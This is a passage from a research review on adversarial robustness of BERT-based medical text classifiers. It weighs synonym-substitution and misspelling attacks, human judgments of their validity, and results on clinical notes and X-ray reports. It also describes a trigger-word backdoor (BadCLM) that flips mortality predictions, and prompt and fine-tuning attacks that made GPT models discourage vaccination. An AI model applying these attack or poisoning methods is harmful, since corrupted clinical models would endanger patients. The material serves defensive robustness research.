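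Altering factual text seems more likely to change its meaning. *OpenFact at CheckThat! 2024* describes the competition entry that attacked misinformation classifiers. Human scorers judged that only 11% of its altered texts kept their meaning. The team examined some of these examples and found that about half introduced false information, including one that changed "professional athlete" to "professional maid".

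### Does each replacement keep the meaning?

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, reached a much harsher verdict by judging individual replacements. They attacked BERT classifiers of news topics and business reviews with TextFooler, BERT-Attack, BAE and PWWS, which takes its synonyms from the dictionary database WordNet. For each attack, they showed crowd workers 100 replacements, each in an 11-word stretch of text with the changed word highlighted. Five workers rated each replacement from 1 to 7 on how much they agreed that it preserved the meaning, with 5 meaning "somewhat agree".

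They then estimated how many complete attacks were valid, counting an attack as valid only if every replacement in it scored at least 5. If $v$ is the share of acceptable replacements and $p(i)$ is the share of successful attacks that replace $i$ words, then

$$P(\text{valid}) \approx \sum_{i} p(i)\, v^{i}$$

For TextFooler, $v$ is about 0.24. An attack that replaces one word therefore has about a 24% chance of being valid, and the chance falls to about 6% for two words and 1.4% for three. Most successful attacks replace more than two words.

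| Attack | Average rating | Replacements rated above 5 | Estimated valid attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 3.47 | 24% | about 4% |
| PWWS | 2.70 | 13% | slightly under 4% |
| BERT-Attack | 2.55 | 7% | under 2% |
| BAE | 1.85 | 3% | about 1% |

Hauser and colleagues conclude that 96% to 99% of the successful attacks do not preserve meaning.

The ratings are direct evidence, but the last column is based on a formula that treats replacements in the same text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think the formula overestimates the share of valid attacks, partly because readers are less likely to accept a sentence with several changes. But if good replacements cluster in certain texts, more attacks are valid than the formula predicts. In the extreme case, where the replacements in a text are either all good or all bad, roughly a quarter of TextFooler's attacks could be valid, so most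 would still fail the test.

### Why the results differ

Jin and colleagues' 92% and Hauser and colleagues' 4% both describe TextFooler but measure different things. A film review can lose the exact meaning of several words and still be clearly negative. Jin and colleagues would count its label as kept, while Hauser and colleagues would reject it if a single replacement scored below 5.

The wording of the question matters too. Jin and colleagues asked whether two sentences were similar. Morris and colleagues warn that people tend to rate sentences that share most of their words as similar, even if the meanings differ. Morris and colleagues instead asked crowd workers whether the changes "preserve the original meaning", on a scale from 1 to 5. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, close to "not sure" and below 4 ("agree"), which Morris and colleagues consider the minimum.

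Such ratings are noisy. On average, only about five of the ten workers who rated an example chose the same answer. In a trial run by Hauser and colleagues, many workers agreed that replacing "good" with "bad" preserves the meaning, apparently because both words fit the sentence. The researchers had to add a note explaining the difference.

### What happens when the attack must keep the meaning?

Morris and colleagues used human ratings to set stricter limits for TextFooler. They raised the minimum similarity between words from 0.5 to 0.9, required a similarity of 0.98 between sentences, and added a grammar checker. The average rating for preserved meaning rose to about 4, but the attack then rarely succeeded against BERT.

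| Texts | Original TextFooler | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, full length | 85.0% | 13.9% |
| Business reviews | 93.2% | 5.3% |
| Film reviews, one sentence | 86.6% | 10.6% |
| Sentence pairs, image captions | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Sentence pairs, varied sources | 95.1% | 14.8% |

The limit on word similarity accounted for most of the drop in success rates. Removing it raised them to between 53% and 87%, while removing the sentence limit instead gave rates of 23% to 45%. The low rates do not seem to be due to a weak search, because on one-sentence film reviews, a far more thorough search under the same strict limits succeeded 12.0% of the time, only slightly more than TextFooler's 10.6%.

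Hauser and colleagues object that such high limits also exclude replacements that people accept. In medicine, the limits could exclude "edema" for "swelling" if vectors learned from general English place the two words too far apart. But more moderate changes also make the attack much less successful. To stop the meaning from drifting, Hauser and colleagues compared every version with the original text rather than the previous version, and the success rate fell from 85% to 25% on news and from 90% to 49% on business reviews. With minimum similarities of 0.8 for words and 0.9 for sentences, it fell to 8% and 11%.

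They also built a defence to test whether the attacks depend on unfamiliar wording. During training, they added copies of the texts in which near neighbours replaced up to 40% of the words. To classify a text, they made eight randomly reworded versions and added up the model's scores. The table shows TextFooler's success rate.

| Texts | Ordinary BERT | Extra training only | Extra training and rewording |
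|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 85.0% | 52.4% | 3.9% |
| Business reviews | 90.5% | 29.8% | 4.4% |

Accuracy on unaltered texts fell by less than one point. PWWS and BERT-Attack also succeeded less than 5% of the time, but only after Hauser and colleagues restricted them to words with a similarity of at least 0.5. That restriction alone cut BERT-Attack's success on news from 79% to 21%. The attacks also searched for weaknesses in the model alone, without the rewording step. Hauser and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an attack on the complete system, so the figures below 5% may be too optimistic.

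In the news texts, the median word that TextFooler removed had occurred 736 times in the training data, while the median replacement had occurred 18 times. BERT-Attack's replacements were much more familiar, with a median of 344 occurrences.

### False synonyms in clinical notes

*Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) sorts replacements into synonyms with the right sense, synonyms with the wrong sense, opposites, other forms of the same word, and everything else. Almost any of these types can change a fact in a clinical note. The examples in this table are invented.

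| Type of word | Original | Possible replacement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | "hypotension on arrival" | "hypertension" | Low blood pressure becomes high |
| Drug name | "started on heparin" | "warfarin" | The patient receives a different blood thinner |
| Severity | "mild narrowing of the valve" | "moderate" | The disease becomes more advanced |
| Negation | "denies chest pain" | "ignores" | The patient now has chest pain |
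| Abbreviation | "98% on RA" (room air) | "arthritis" | An oxygen reading becomes nonsense |
| Everyday word with a medical sense | "unremarkable chest X-ray" | "mediocre" | A normal result becomes a complaint about quality |

Word vectors can also be close for words that differ in meaning but aren't opposites, such as "mild" and "moderate" or "heparin" and "warfarin", because doctors use them in nearly identical sentences. TextFooler's vectors are tuned to push opposites apart, but that tuning may not separate these pairs. An abbreviation has one vector for all its meanings, so its nearest neighbours may match the wrong meaning.

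The attack's other filters do little to prevent changes in meaning. Most of the replacements in the table have the same part of speech as the original, so a part-of-speech filter would accept them. Changing one word in a long note barely affects a similarity score for the whole text. BAE requires a sentence similarity of 0.936, stricter than TextFooler's limit of 0.878, but Hauser and colleagues' workers rated its replacements lowest.

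Changing a fact in a text does not always change its correct label. In the example from Mondal where "hydrochloride" replaced "clozapine", a reader could still tell whether the sentence described a harmful reaction. If the task were to detect patients on clozapine, the correct label would change. The same altered sentence can therefore be a valid adversarial example for one classifier but not for another.

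### Would a clinician keep the label?

Maulana and colleagues print in full one successful attack from their test on lung descriptions. The patient reports a cough that has lasted for months, wheezing, weight loss and thick, curved nails. TextFooler replaced ten of the text's 69 words, which changed the predicted category from obstructive pulmonary disease to degenerative infectious disease.

Some of the changes are harmless or merely clumsy. "Chest" became "lungs", and "I feel very tired" became "i smell much weary", which is bad English, though a reader could probably guess what the patient meant. But "mucus" also became "pus", which suggests an infection, whereas people cough up mucus with many lung conditions. A clinician might still favour obstructive disease because of the wheezing and the long history, but would have a new reason to consider the category the classifier chose.

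This example is therefore weak evidence of a fault. Maulana and colleagues could have tested for one by restoring "mucus" and keeping the other nine changes. If the classifier still predicted an infectious disease, the example would be much stronger evidence. If it returned to its original answer, that would mean it had responded to a medically relevant word.

Maulana and colleagues report no human check of the labels, only the average similarity scores. They used the TextAttack toolkit. Its developers' *On Quality of Generated Adversarial Examples and How to Set Attack Contraints* tells users to be "EXTREMELY mindful" of the quality of altered texts and recommends using human ratings to set the limits on an attack.

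Invalid examples could also distort the comparison between models. If the same share of examples were invalid for MedBERT and the random forest, MedBERT would still be about three times as easy to fool. The gap would close only if the forest's examples were about three times as likely to be valid as MedBERT's. Nobody has checked whether they were, but it is possible, since they were slightly more similar to the original texts.

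### What medical experts found

Few studies have asked medical experts to judge altered text, but Mondal had two biomedical experts do so. They judged 100 texts per attack on each of two datasets, all altered to fool a BERT classifier that detects harmful drug reactions. The experts decided whether each text described such a reaction and rated its naturalness from 1 to 5, a score that also covered grammar and similarity to the original. Mondal does not say whether the experts treated patients.

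| Attack | Correct label, Twitter posts | Correct label, case reports | Naturalness, Twitter posts | Naturalness, case reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 85% | 78% | 3.78 | 3.55 |
| BAE | 88% | 84% | 3.95 | 3.89 |
| BBAEG | 94% | 90% | 4.23 | 4.56 |

BBAEG, the attack that uses medical thesauri, kept the label most often, which suggests that medical synonyms do less damage than general ones. BAE did far better here than in the survey of film and business reviews, perhaps because a different word for a symptom rarely removes all mention of a drug reaction.

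These figures allow a rough correction to the attack success rates. On case reports, TextFooler turned 31% of BERT's correct answers into errors. If 78% of those altered texts kept their label, about 24% of the correct answers became real errors. The same calculation lowers BBAEG's rate from 36% to about 33%. The correction may be too large, because the experts may also have disagreed with some of the dataset's labels on unaltered texts, and Mondal does not report how often they agreed.

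Experts may not notice that a text has been altered, whether or not its meaning has changed. In *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), two PhD candidates in medicine searched 200 medical texts for ones that attackers had planted to mislead a system that looks up documents. Their average F-score was 0.49 when 20 of the texts were planted and 0.09 when only two were. The planted texts were not word-substitution attacks, and the candidates were not asked whether a label had changed, but the result suggests that a quick expert reading is a poor safeguard against subtle changes.

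### How far to discount the success rates

How much to discount a reported success rate depends on what counts as a valid example. If readers only have to give the altered text the same label as the original, the best evidence suggests that about 80% to 90% of TextFooler's successes are valid. A reported success rate of 85% would then become roughly 70% to 75%. For attacks that use masked language models, the valid share ranges from little better than chance to nearly 90%, depending on the attack and the task.

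If every replacement must preserve the meaning, attack success rates fall much further. Under the limits set by Morris and colleagues, they fell from between 85% and 95% to between 5% and 15%. The stricter standard suits clinical notes better, because a note often serves several purposes and a fact that is irrelevant to one classifier may matter to the next reader. But these figures come from reviews and sentence pairs. The rate for clinical notes could be higher or lower, and to find out, a hospital would need clinicians to judge a sample of altered notes.

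Wrong answers on garbled text can still matter. Real notes contain dictation errors, scanning errors and fragments pasted from other records, and staff may not notice the problem if a classifier gives nonsense a confident label. Dyrmishi and colleagues argue that unnatural text is no real threat where people read it, and their participants identified 60% of the altered reviews as computer-altered. But readers can't catch altered text in time if software acts on the classifier's answer before anyone reads the note. For a sentence like "i smell much weary", a safer system would report low confidence and pass the text to a person.

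## How far do medical models fall under attack?

Most attacks on BERT have used film reviews, business reviews and news. Medical versions of BERT also lose accuracy under attack, by an average of about 20 percentage points in the broadest set of tests and by more than 50 points on patient notes. Two experiments, one on patient notes and the other on chest X-ray reports, most closely resemble a hospital classifying its own documents. The classifiers failed seriously in both, but neither experiment gives a reliable estimate of how often an attack on a hospital's classifier would succeed.

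### Research abstracts and clinical sentences

Moradi and Samwald ran the broadest tests. They fine-tuned BioBERT, SciBERT, BioMed-RoBERTa and Bio-ClinicalBERT on five tasks.

| Task | Text | What the model decides | Test examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioText | Research abstracts | Which of eight relations links a disease and a treatment | 368 |
| PubMed-RCT | Research abstracts | Whether a sentence gives background, objective, method, result or conclusion | 5,000 |
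| PubMed-QA | Research abstracts | The answer to a research question | 1,000 |
| MedNLI | Clinical sentence pairs | Whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it, or neither | 1,422 |
| MedSTS | Clinical sentence pairs | How similar two sentences are, from 0 to 5 | 318 |

Only MedNLI and MedSTS use clinical text, and they use single sentences rather than whole notes. The MedSTS sentences come from Mayo Clinic records. In MedNLI, the first sentence of each pair comes from MIMIC-III, the intensive care database, and a clinician wrote the second.

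The four attacks were HotFlip, DeepWordBug, TextBugger and TextFooler. HotFlip and TextBugger can change either letters or words, and TextBugger has white-box and black-box versions, so Moradi and Samwald ran four character-level and four word-level attacks on each model for every task. They also adapted the attacks to medicine. For TextBugger and TextFooler, they took replacement words from vectors trained on biomedical papers, and for TextFooler's sentence filter, they used a version of BioBERT trained to measure similarity.

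Scores fell by an average of 21 points under character-level attacks and 18.9 points under word-level attacks. The table shows the average loss in points on each task. Its figures for single models are averages over the four word-level attacks, calculated from the paper's results.

| Task | BioBERT | SciBERT | BioMed-RoBERTa | Bio-ClinicalBERT | All models, word level | All models, character level |
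|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioText | 19.5 | 19.1 | 17.4 | 16.4 | 18.1 | 21.0 |
| PubMed-RCT | 22.5 | 22.1 | 22.9 | 23.9 | 22.8 | 25.2 |
| PubMed-QA | 16.7 | 17.5 | 18.0 | 19.7 | 17.9 | 20.1 |
| MedNLI | 18.7 | 16.9 | 19.6 | 16.3 | 17.9 | 18.9 |
| MedSTS | 17.7 | 18.9 | 18.2 | 16.7 | 17.8 | 19.8 |

The points refer to accuracy in the MedNLI and PubMed-QA rows, an F-score in the BioText and PubMed-RCT rows, and correlation with human ratings in the MedSTS row.

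The models lost most on PubMed-RCT, which involves classifying sentences by their role in an abstract. Moradi and Samwald suggest that simple tasks are easier to attack than complex ones, but the word-level loss on BioText, also a classification task, is close to the losses on the harder tasks. Another possible reason is that a sentence's role often depends on its phrasing. For example, BioBERT correctly labelled a sentence about the best vaccination strategy against meningococcal disease as background. After the attack changed five words, including "strategy" to "approach" and "disease" to "illness", BioBERT labelled it as methods.

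Character changes did more damage than word changes on all five tasks. Moradi and Samwald think this is because a misspelled word splits into pieces that rarely appear together in the training data. The filters may also explain part of the gap, since they limit which words an attack can use.

White-box attacks reportedly did more damage than black-box ones in general. With TextBugger's word changes, the white-box version lowered the models' scores by 19.8 points on average and the black-box version by 18.3. With its character changes, the black-box version did more damage, lowering scores by 21.8 points compared with 20.3 for the white-box version. An attacker who can see inside a model can always ignore the extra information, so a good white-box search should do at least as well as a black-box one. TextBugger's white-box search apparently missed some effective misspellings.

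### Why the losses are smaller than on reviews

These losses are mild compared with those in other studies. On MedNLI, TextFooler cut BioBERT's accuracy from 85.6% to 68.5%, turning about 20% of its correct answers into errors. On general sentence pairs, Jin and colleagues' version of TextFooler turned 89% to 96% of BERT's correct answers into errors.

Medical text or medical pretraining is unlikely to make BERT four times as hard to fool, since TextFooler also fooled MedBERT on 85% of the lung descriptions. A weaker attack is a more likely explanation. The adapted TextFooler used different word vectors and a different sentence filter, and either could have left it with fewer usable replacements. The losses are also surprisingly uniform, falling between 11.2 and 27.5 points for all 160 combinations of task, model and attack, although the attacks work in very different ways. A shared limit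 on the number of changes could explain this, but that is only a guess because the results do not include perturbation rates.

Some of the replacements are also doubtful. In one MedNLI pair, the first sentence reports the results of a heart tracing and a scan, and the second states that the patient has "an acute STEMI", a type of heart attack. The pair is correctly labelled as entailment, meaning that the second sentence follows from the first. The attack changed "acute" to "severe" and altered other words, and BioBERT changed its answer to neutral. Moradi and Samwald present this as an example of a change that preserves meaning. But "acute" describes how suddenly a condition develops, not how severe it is. The test results in the first sentence do not establish the severity of the heart attack, so neutral is a reasonable answer to the altered pair.

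The misspellings are better evidence of vulnerability. BioBERT gave two sentences about a patient who denies shortness of breath a similarity score of only 3 after the attack introduced errors such as "shotrness" and "braething". The human rating was 4.5, and no reader would lower it because of the spelling.

### Finding the names of diseases and drugs

Two studies attacked BERT models that label each word in a text as part of a disease or chemical name or as neither. Unlike a document classifier, which labels the whole text, these models can be right about some words in a sentence and wrong about others. The results still matter for classifiers because they show how much BERT depends on the exact form of a medical name. A hospital may also use such a model as a first step, for example to list the drugs in a note before another program checks them.

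Araujo and colleagues altered medical terms that a separate program had found in PubMed abstracts. Besides the UMLS synonyms described earlier, they tried two kinds of typing error, swapping two neighbouring letters in each word of a term or replacing one letter with one next to it on the keyboard. They compared two BERT models, one pretrained on PubMed alone and the other on PubMed and MIMIC-III notes. The table shows F-scores.

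| Terms | Pretraining | Original | Synonyms | Keyboard errors | Swapped letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals | PubMed | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Chemicals | PubMed and MIMIC-III | 0.89 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Diseases | PubMed | 0.84 | 0.36 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Diseases | PubMed and MIMIC-III | 0.83 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.47 |

Every change here hits a word that the model has to find, unlike random changes to a whole text, and the score for diseases falls by more than half in most of the tests. Araujo and colleagues attribute the larger fall for diseases than for chemicals to the larger number of disease names in the data, all of which they altered. This explanation is unconvincing because the F-score depends on the proportion of names the model gets right, and a longer list does not lower it by itself. Disease names may have less distinctive spellings than chemical names, many of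 which a model can recognise from an ending such as "-pam".

In *Breaking BERT*, Dirkson, Verberne and Kraaij (2021) adapted TextFooler, which searches for word replacements that change a model's output. Their version leaves the medical term unchanged and replaces the words around it, starting with those that matter most for recognising the term. They tested BERT, BioBERT and SciBERT on two collections of PubMed abstracts, one labelled for diseases and the other for diseases and chemicals. The table shows the share of correctly recognised terms that each model got completely or partly wrong after the attack.

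| Model | Diseases, completely wrong | Diseases, partly wrong | Diseases and chemicals, completely wrong | Diseases and chemicals, partly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 20.2% | 29.3% | 38.8% | 45.9% |
| BioBERT | 20.9% | 30.1% | 37.9% | 44.8% |
| SciBERT | 26.4% | 39.0% | 45.0% | 53.3% |

A single changed word was responsible for 65% of the terms that BioBERT got wrong in one collection and 75% in the other. The most damaging changes were usually within one or two words of the term. BERT models were especially vulnerable when a rare synonym replaced a common word, such as "salubrious" for "healthy".

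SciBERT was the weakest of the three. Dirkson and colleagues suggest that its scientific vocabulary makes it more sensitive to everyday English words near a term. Mondal also reports larger losses for SciBERT (40–50%) than for BioBERT (35–45%) in the tests on drug side effects. In Moradi and Samwald's tests, however, SciBERT did about as well as the others, so the evidence that its vocabulary is a weakness is mixed.

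In a second attack, Dirkson and colleagues replaced the term itself with another of the same type, for example changing "clonazepam" to "lorazepam". The drug is different, but the correct label is still "chemical". This attack fooled all three models on more than 99% of terms.

That figure sounds worse than it is, because the attack could try up to 50 replacements for each term and needed only one to work. Even a fairly good model, with an independent 10% chance of missing each replacement, would be fooled 99.5% of the time over 50 attempts (1 − 0.9<sup>50</sup>). A more useful result is that the successful replacements were significantly rarer in the training data than the original terms, so a model of this kind could miss a new drug even if nobody was trying to fool it.

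### Patient notes

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Medical Specialty Classification Based on Semiadversarial Data Augmentation*, fine-tuned BioBERT to sort 3,140 patient notes into 18 medical specialties, then attacked the classifier on whole notes. The notes describe first consultations, procedures and other visits, and their most common length after cleaning was 180 to 230 words. The classifier was 73.0% accurate before the attack. The attacks could change at most 10% of the words, or about 20 in a typical note, and had to keep the similarity between the original and altered notes at 0.84 or higher.

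| Attack | What it changes | After-attack accuracy | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Attack | Words | 17.2% | 76.4% |
| TextFooler | Words | 20.1% | 72.4% |
| DeepWordBug | Letters | 37.4% | 48.6% |
| TextBugger | Letters and words | 40.6% | 43.0% |

This is the most direct evidence that word-substitution attacks work on BERT classifiers of patient notes. The attack success rates were close to those on film and business reviews, even with the 10% limit. Word changes also did more damage than letter changes, whereas Moradi and Samwald found the reverse on sentences. TextFooler's success depended on being able to query the classifier with about 1,200 altered versions of each note.

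The classifier was not very accurate even on unaltered notes, which may have made it easier to attack. Many notes could reasonably belong to more than one specialty, and some specialties had few training examples. When a classifier scores two specialties almost equally, a small change to the text can switch its prediction. A task with two clear categories might be harder to attack.

Another weakness is that Zhang and colleagues do not say who wrote the notes or whether they come from hospital records, only that they took them from a contest on Kaggle, a data science website. They also describe the sample inconsistently. In one place, they say they attacked 200 notes and repeated the experiment three times. In another, they report the same accuracies for 1,000 test notes, although they set aside only a fifth of the 3,140 notes, or 628, for testing.

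Zhang and colleagues do not report asking clinicians to label the altered notes. This omission is less serious for sorting notes by specialty than for diagnosis, because a wrong drug name or symptom would rarely move a note from one specialty to another. But changing the name of the affected organ could. Zhang and colleagues believe that such nouns carry much of the information about a note's specialty, so the attack probably targets them often.

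They also trained ordinary BERT (69.4% accuracy), a convolutional network (65.2%) and a recurrent network (70.5%) on the same notes, but they report attacks only on BioBERT. Attacking all four models would have given the first comparison of BERT with simpler neural networks under attack on whole patient notes.

### Chest X-ray reports

In the second experiment, reported in *Assessing the adversarial robustness of multimodal medical AI systems*, Mozhegova, Khattak and colleagues (2025) used 3,999 real hospital reports on chest X-rays from Indiana University, each with a front and a side image. They fine-tuned Bio-ClinicalBERT to decide from the report whether the X-ray was normal, and trained a separate network to decide from the images.

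They then attacked the reports in two ways, by replacing 20% or 40% of the words with WordNet synonyms and by deleting half the words. Synonym replacement cut the text model's F-score to 37.32 out of 100, while deletion left it at 81.08.

The gap is striking because deletion removes more of the original words than replacement does. One possible reason is that deleting a word only removes evidence, while a strange replacement can add misleading evidence. Radiology reports also contain repetition, so deleting "no acute disease" may still leave "the lungs are clear."

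But 81.08 may be only about three points better than the score of a model that called every report abnormal. About 64% of the reports describe some abnormality, so such a model would score about 78 if the F-score treats "abnormal" as the category to detect. On the same assumption, a score of 37.32 means the model missed roughly two thirds or more of the abnormal reports, which would be dangerous in a hospital.

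The synonyms are very poor because WordNet lists several senses of each word and the attack used the wrong one. Mozhegova and colleagues print altered reports containing "The lungs are authorize", "Pleural infinite are unmortgaged" and "The mediastinal contours are convention". The originals probably described clear lungs, clear pleural spaces and normal contours. To clear a plan can mean to authorise it, and a house clear of debt is unmortgaged. Another report mentions "cold-shoulder megacardia", probably from "slight cardiomegaly" (a mildly enlarged heart), because to slight somebody is to cold-shoulder them.

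"Clear" and "normal" are also the words that matter most in this task. A reader who saw "the lungs are authorize" might guess the meaning from the rest of the report, but could not be sure. The experiment therefore shows that Bio-ClinicalBERT fails badly on garbled reports, but not how it would handle a careful attack with words a radiologist might use.

### Do images protect the text model?

A system that also uses the X-ray might detect when the report is wrong. Mozhegova and colleagues combined the text and image models in three ways. Early fusion joins the internal vectors of both models and trains one classifier on the result. Late fusion trains the models separately, then trains a final layer to weigh their outputs. The ensemble adds their scores.

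The table shows F-scores. The image attack makes small changes to the pixels, calculated from the image model's gradients, and leaves the report alone.

| Attack | Text or image model alone | Early fusion | Late fusion | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 94.94 | 93.73 | 91.88 |
| Synonyms in the report | 37.32 (text) | 49.60 | 33.04 | 57.22 |
| Half the words deleted | 81.08 (text) | 79.94 | 79.68 | 80.66 |
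| Small changes to the images | 0.00 (image) | 90.54 | 92.25 | 14.65 |
| Synonyms and small image changes | – | 12.54 | 31.34 | 0.70 |

The late-fusion results support Mozhegova and colleagues' conclusion that models with both kinds of input are more robust than models with one, but only for attacks on the images. Against synonym replacement in the text, late fusion scored 33.04, slightly worse than the text model alone, and it did not help against deletion either.

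Late fusion still scored 92.25 when the image attack drove the image model's score to zero. The final layer had apparently learned to rely mostly on the text, which makes sense because the image model was much weaker than the text model. This reliance would explain why such a system resists attacks on the images but fails when somebody alters the report.

The ensemble weights both models equally, and it did best against synonyms, at 57.22. The trade-off was a score of 14.65 when the attack changed the images. A hospital that adds images to protect a text classifier would therefore need to check how much weight the combined system gives them, and would need an image model good enough to justify that weight.

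### Pathology reports and discharge summaries

Two other studies attacked classifiers of real clinical documents. Both used convolutional networks, so they show what can go wrong with such documents but provide no direct evidence about BERT.

Fatehi, Alasad and Alawad (2023), in *Towards Adversarial Attacks for Clinical Document Classification*, trained a network to sort cancer pathology reports into 25 cancer types, with an F-score of 0.96. They attacked it by inserting the name of a cancer type into every report, or by replacing every cancer type mentioned in a report with a single type. These attacks required no search and no access to the model.

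| Change to every report | "Breast" | "Sarcoma" | "Lymphoma" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three copies added at the end | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Three copies added at the beginning | 0.25 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Three copies added at random places | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| All cancer type names replaced | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The replacement attack is a poor test because the correct label may well have changed if a report on a kidney tumour now mentions only the breast. The insertion attack is fairer, since a pathologist would ignore "breast breast breast" at the end of the report, but it still cut the F-score from 0.96 to 0.23.

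The same three words did much less harm when Fatehi and colleagues scattered them through the report. Three adjacent copies can fall inside one of the network's windows, where they probably activate any filter that detects "breast" very strongly. BERT has no such windows, so this result may not apply to it. Misspelling the target names wherever they occurred lowered the score only to 0.92, which suggests that the network could usually identify the cancer type from other words.

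In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems for ICD-9 Code Assignment*, Raja and Tuwani (2020) attacked a network that assigns ICD-9 codes to discharge summaries from MIMIC-III. ICD-9 is an international list of codes for diseases and procedures, and hospitals use such codes to claim payment. The network chose among the 50 most common codes, and they measured the share of its top five choices that were correct.

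The attack was white-box and changed only letters. It used the gradient to find the word with the most influence, tried every possible insertion, deletion, swap or neighbouring-key error in that word, and kept the most harmful one. It repeated this for 10, 20 or 30 words. For comparison, Raja and Tuwani also ran a version that chose the words at random.

| How the attack chose words | No misspellings | 10 words | 20 words | 30 words |
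|---|---|---|---|---|
| By gradient | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| At random | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The summaries averaged about 1,400 tokens, so 30 misspellings affect less than 3% of the text. Errors such as "tacheostomy" and "hypertnesion" would not look out of place in a hastily typed note.

Raja and Tuwani take the small effect of random errors as a sign that the network is fairly robust to ordinary typing mistakes. The attack still picked the most damaging misspelling of each randomly chosen word, which makes the test harsher than ordinary typing. But the test stopped at 30 errors, and some notes contain more.

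The network has a fixed word list, so one wrong letter can make it miss a diagnosis. Raja and Tuwani expect models that use word pieces, as BERT does, to fail as well, but they did not test one. Their attack sometimes made the network more accurate. In one summary, misspellings raised the share of correct codes from 0.2 to 0.8, which shows that the network's answers depended only loosely on the note's content.

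### Newer attacks on intensive care notes

More recent work on MIMIC-III notes has tried other kinds of attack. *BadCLM* (Lyu, Bi and colleagues, 2024) attacked four models fine-tuned to predict whether a patient will die in hospital: ordinary BERT, BioBERT, BioMed-RoBERTa and Bio-ClinicalBERT. The study used 14,068 hospital visits for training and 3,107 for testing.

The method is a backdoor, a form of poisoning. The attacker inserts a meaningless trigger, such as "mn" or "cf", into some of the training notes and changes their labels. During training, the attacker also pushes some of the model's attention mechanisms to focus on the trigger. The finished model works normally unless a note contains the trigger, in which case it gives the answer the attacker chose.

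| Model | AUC on ordinary notes, clean model | AUC on ordinary notes, backdoored model | Attack success rate with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.77 | 0.76 | 88% |
| BioBERT | 0.76 | 0.75 | 90% |
| BioMed-RoBERTa | 0.83 | 0.86 | 91% |
| Bio-ClinicalBERT | 0.79 | 0.79 | 91% |

The backdoor barely changed the model's AUC, which is the probability that it gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to one who survived. A hospital that tested the model only on ordinary notes would therefore not notice the backdoor. With Bio-ClinicalBERT, the attack changed "death" predictions to "alive" 90.3% of the time, and "alive" to "death" at the same rate.

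This experiment uses real notes and fine-tuned BERT classifiers, but it doesn't measure how easily synonyms would fool a cleanly trained model. The attacker must control the training, for example by supplying the hospital with a finished model.

*Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* describes attacks on larger language models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o) with 1,200 MIMIC-III notes. The attackers altered the models' hidden instructions or fine-tuning data so that the models would discourage COVID-19 vaccination, prescribe ibuprofen more often and recommend unnecessary scans. Because the attacks did not target the patient notes themselves, these results cannot fill the gap in the evidence on word substitution.

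### How much of the evidence concerns BERT on real notes?

The two experiments that changed words in whole clinical documents to fool a fine-tuned BERT classifier are small. One covers about 600 attacks on patient notes, if the first account of that sample is right, and the other covers at most about 800 X-ray reports. The origin of the notes is unknown, and the reports contain synonyms that no radiologist would use. Neither paper reports a check by clinicians.

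This evidence is enough to reject the idea that medical pretraining or the style of clinical writing protects BERT, but not to predict an attack success rate for a particular hospital. The best available figure is TextFooler's 72% success rate on patient notes. It would fall to roughly 60% to 65% if the original label were still correct for only 80% to 90% of the altered notes, as in the better human checks of TextFooler on other texts.

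The gap is largest for the tasks with the most serious consequences. Sorting a note by specialty mainly affects where it is filed. A classifier that predicts readmission or death reads longer, messier documents and must detect weaker signals, which could make it easier for an attack to move its score across a cut-off. The documents' length could also protect it, because changing a few words in one 512-token stretch may hardly affect the combined score.

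### Did pretraining on clinical notes help?

Bio-ClinicalBERT is BioBERT with extra training on MIMIC-III notes, so these two models give the cleanest comparison. In all 16 of Moradi and Samwald's tests on the two clinical tasks, Bio-ClinicalBERT had the highest score after the attack or tied for it. They conclude that clinical pretraining made it less sensitive to attack.

Pretraining on clinical notes brings only a small benefit. Under word-level attacks, Bio-ClinicalBERT lost 2.5 points less than BioBERT on MedNLI and 1 point less on MedSTS. Part of the MedNLI advantage could come from Bio-ClinicalBERT's pretraining notes being from the same database as the test sentences. Bio-ClinicalBERT did worse than BioBERT on two of the three research tasks, losing 1.4 points more on PubMed-RCT and 3 points more on PubMed-QA. Averaged over all five tasks, their word-level losses were almost equal,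 at 19.0 and 18.6 points.

Araujo and colleagues, by contrast, found that BERT pretrained on PubMed alone usually handled altered text better than BERT pretrained on both PubMed and MIMIC-III. But their test data came from research papers, so pretraining on MIMIC-III's clinical notes was less relevant than pretraining on PubMed. For disease names, the two models were within three points of each other under every change.

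The larger differences for chemical names may come from a mistake in the table. The model with clinical pretraining scored 0.58 on keyboard errors and 0.73 on swapped letters, while the other scored 0.71 and 0.58. After Araujo and colleagues retrained both models on altered text, swapped letters were clearly harder than keyboard errors for both. If the first model's two scores were switched, the models were almost equally robust. On pairs of biomedical sentences, the PubMed model held up better against typing errors, with a correlation of about 0.76 compared with 0.62 to 0.66. But that dataset has only 100 pairs, so a few could account for much of the gap.

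Pretraining on text that resembles the task therefore seems to help a little, but pretraining on clinical notes gives no general protection. It can do little against nonsensical replacements, as Bio-ClinicalBERT's F-score of 37.32 on the altered X-ray reports shows.

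## Do clinical models also fail when nobody is attacking them?

Clinical models also fail without an attacker. A single typing error or abbreviation in a short medical text can lower a BERT model's average score by several points. Ordinary errors do less damage than a directed attack, but they are common in clinical notes because staff misspell words, leave out units and write "SOB" for "shortness of breath". Some models also fail in the opposite way, giving the same answer even when a fact it should depend on is deleted from the note.

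### Simulated noise in clinical text

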